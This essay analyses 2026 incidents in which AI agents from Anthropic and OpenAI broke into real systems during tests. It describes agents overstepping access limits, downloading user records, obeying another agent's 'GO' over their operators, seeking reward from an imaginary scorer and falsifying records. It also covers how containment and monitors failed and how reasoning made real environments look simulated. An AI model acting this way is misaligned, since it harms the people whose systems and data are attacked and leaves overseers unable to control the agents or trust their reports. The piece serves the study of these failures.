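Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to think their targets were simulated. By September it instead attributed the attacks to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. If that is right, we would expect an agent to explain away signs that it ought to stop, but to stop when someone states the limit plainly or lets it drop the task.

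Mythos 5 fits this description closely. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic then replayed the moment the model settled on its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of runs.

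Reminders of the rules quickly lost their effect. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time immediately after a message restating which systems were in scope, but only 40 per cent of the time three steps later.

Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so further proof did not change its behaviour, but prohibitions did. It acted against the company's site in about 69 per cent of replays. That fell to 23 per cent when the site displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator forbade it.

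The research model may have stopped through luck rather than good judgement. When Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5 per cent of runs. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have about a 57 per cent chance (0.945¹⁰) of still attacking after 100 actions and about a 6 per cent chance after 500. If its decisions were closely linked, as Anthropic thinks possible, it might never have stopped.

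OpenAI's agents acted recklessly even though they were not confused about where they were. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Training probably contributed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their tools failed, and sometimes earned rewards for it. OpenAI's agents also worked for days to satisfy an imaginary scorer, which is a striking case of reward-seeking outside an experiment designed to measure it.

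Many agents worked on problems other than their own, which is the hardest fact to reconcile with this explanation. OpenAI found that the agents adopted goals from one another, and suspects that they had overgeneralised from training in teamwork. One agent paused because it had no authority to harm real infrastructure, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. So an agent may pursue a task recklessly even when the task no longer comes from the people who launched it.

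### Weak security around a capable tool

Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, blamed weak containment rather than any inner drive towards autonomy, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos took a similar view in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, calling the Hugging Face attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story". On this view, effective containment would have prevented the harm, whatever the models were inclined to do.

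That is probably true of Anthropic's four cases, and Anthropic agrees that properly isolated environments would have prevented them. OpenAI had also made it easier for its agents to break in. One of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled July's security incident didn't understand what it meant. The company wasn't monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

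But weak containment explains how the agents got out better than it explains what they did next. A person who finds an unlocked door at work doesn't usually go and burgle the neighbours. There was no barrier to fail in the AISI evaluation where Mythos 5 attacked real people, because AISI had deliberately given it internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes. Models also behave differently in the same surroundings. In a simulated version of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. (The newer models did so only after stating that the scenario was simulated, so their rate in real systems could be different.)

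In *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, Sam (2026) blames the break-ins on the culture of the companies rather than on incompetence or rogue AI. He thinks the companies expect AI to develop alien motives and are working, perhaps unintentionally, to make that happen. The companies did choose to run models that were capable hackers without the usual safeguards, but a wish to measure the models' full abilities explains that choice just as well.

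Each break-in needed both a way out and an agent disposed to use it, so security and disposition are not really competing explanations. The evidence is much stronger for recklessness than for a drive for autonomy, at least in the cases investigators have examined closely.

### What breadth contributed

To upload its package to PyPI, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address. It tried many providers, hunted for a phone number, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Finally it found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. None of this was part of the skill that Anthropic was testing. A general model could do all of it, while a program that could only find flaws in code would have been stuck at the registration form.

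OpenAI's agents similarly used abilities that had little to do with hacking. They divided up the work, recruited volunteers, and began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. They also kept going when things went wrong. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face counted in the attack failed, according to Fortune (2026).

Broad capability also helped the agents justify their actions. The research model wrote roughly 50,000 tokens about whether the internet it had reached was real, ran sensible experiments, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. A narrower system could not have invented this explanation. A broader understanding of the world should make innocent misreadings rarer, but it also gives a model driven to finish its task more ways to explain away the evidence.

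Even so, broad capability did not determine what the agents did. Some read the message board, recognised the attack as unethical and left. Mythos 5.1, the most capable model Anthropic compared, behaved much better in the replays than Mythos 5.

### Why it matters if no agent wanted people gone

Nobody has found an agent in these cases that had the goal of removing people, but the break-ins still did harm. Opus 4.7, for example, downloaded a company's user records. The agents overrode people's decisions about which systems to open and to whom because those decisions stood in the way of a score. An order to shut down can also stand in the way of a score, so an agent that disregards access limits for the sake of its task may disregard a shutdown order too. The harm such an agent can do will grow with its abilities, even if its goals stay trivial.

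Clear instructions stopped most of Anthropic's models in the replays, and some of OpenAI's agents waited when Hugging Face revoked their stolen passwords. But people can give such instructions only if they know what the agents are doing. OpenAI's security team connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, and Anthropic discovered it in August.

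Better monitoring should shorten these delays, but reckless agents can evade it unintentionally. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning made the environment look simulated. The agents that falsified their records at OpenAI were trying to fool a scorer, but a person checking those records would have seen the same false entries.
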